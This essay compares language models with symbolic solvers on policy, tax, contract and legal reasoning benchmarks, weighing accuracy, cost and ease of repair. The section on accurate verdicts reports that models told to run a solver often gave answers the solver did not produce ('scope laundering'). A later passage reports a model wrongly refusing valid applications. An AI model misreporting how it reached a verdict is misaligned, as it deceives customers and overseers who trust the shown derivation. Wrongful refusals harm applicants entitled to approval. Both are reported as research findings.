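Without good rules, a solver has no dependable advantage. In *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a new Prolog program for each hard question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the right airline baggage fee 6.2% of the time when it answered directly and 5.7% of the time through Prolog. Adding worked examples that people had vetted raised the Prolog score to 85.8%. On tax calculations, however, the same model scored 41.2% directly and about 22% through Prolog, with or without examples. Across the benchmark, the Prolog programs gave fewer wrong answers than the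 direct method but failed to answer more often. That difference could favour Prolog where errors are expensive, as the costs in the tax study suggest.

The reasoner does slightly better in contract review. Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 40 company guidelines and four confidentiality agreements. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplying the facts, PolicyGuard got 87.1% of decisions right, compared with 85.0% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6 reading the guidelines in Anthropic's Cowork tool, a difference of about three decisions out of 160.

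Another of their experiments separated the effect of clearer rules from that of the solver, a comparison missing from the insurance study. On all 95 guidelines and five agreements, GPT-4.1 was right 76.1% of the time with the original guidelines. Adding a sharpened version of each rule as ordinary text raised this to 84.4%, and the full system scored 93.4%. Clearer wording alone thus produced nearly half the gain, so an expert's work on a policy may be worth paying for even if no solver uses the result.

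There is also direct evidence that decomposition becomes less useful as models improve. Mazza and Levi's method can split a policy into narrow questions or leave it whole, whichever works better. For one task with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three models used to answer the questions, it selected a single question. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise found that solvers could help when a problem needs more complex reasoning than the model can manage, but that models handled shallow deductions well on their own.

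A solver can still save money by allowing a smaller model and a shorter prompt. In the baggage test by Nair and colleagues, the logical system used about 1,200 tokens per question, a tenth of what a model needed to read the whole policy. But for the short workplace policy, it used nearly twice as many tokens as the model alone. Jurayj and colleagues put the cost of running a model at under $1 per tax question, so these savings matter mainly to an operator that makes very many cheap decisions, such as the refund shop.

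The objection is therefore strongest for short policies that depend on judgement and weakest for long calculations under changing rules. All these comparisons used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so a reasoner probably now improves accuracy on an even narrower range of policies.

### Accurate verdicts without a derivation

A model can match the reasoner's accuracy without supplying a derivation. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if statements followed from clauses in confidentiality agreements, contradicted them, or did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63.1% of the time when it worked from the text. When it translated the text into logic, accuracy was 74.5% if the solver Z3 classified the statement from the formulas and 83.0% if the model classified it. All five models in the study were more accurate than the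 solver when they translated the text and then classified the statements themselves.

The more accurate method had a serious defect. The researchers told the models to classify each example by running the solver, but the models often reported an answer the solver did not give, which the researchers call "scope laundering". A customer who saw formulas followed by a verdict would assume that the verdict came from the formulas. Claude also wrongly classified an unsupported statement as following logically in 8.9% of examples, compared with 3.9% for Z3.

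The value of a genuine derivation depends on how often someone needs it. Suppose that a stronger model matches the corrected rules on accuracy, that 2% of claimants contest the decision, and that a derivation saves the insurer an hour of work, or $50, each time they do. The average saving is $1 per claim, so a $20,000 expert check pays for itself after 20,000 claims. A benefits office that must justify every refusal would recover the cost much sooner, while a shop that sells kettles might never recover it.

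Explicit rules are also easier to repair. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused seven of 68 applications under an invented law with nested exceptions. They rewrote the prompt to target the mistake. Wrongful refusals fell to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applications, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. Correcting a formal rule can also cause new errors, as the December exception showed, but a solver can search for conflicts before they affect customers.

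By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues see this as a danger for regulated businesses, since accuracy that rose without notice could also fall. A formal rule engine removes only part of this danger, because if a hosted model encodes the cases, an update to that model can change the facts the engine receives. The engine's perfect score on their main benchmark means little, because the benchmark's correct answers came from the same kind of formal rules. On 949 questions from an outside legal benchmark, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three frontier models, though the prompt format explains much of its largest lead.

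The company Aethis is now trying its symbolic reasoning engine on British immigration cases, where solicitors review the engine's evaluations and make every decision themselves. Since no case is decided without a solicitor, having experts check the rules is worth the cost only if the checked rules make solicitors' decisions quicker or better.
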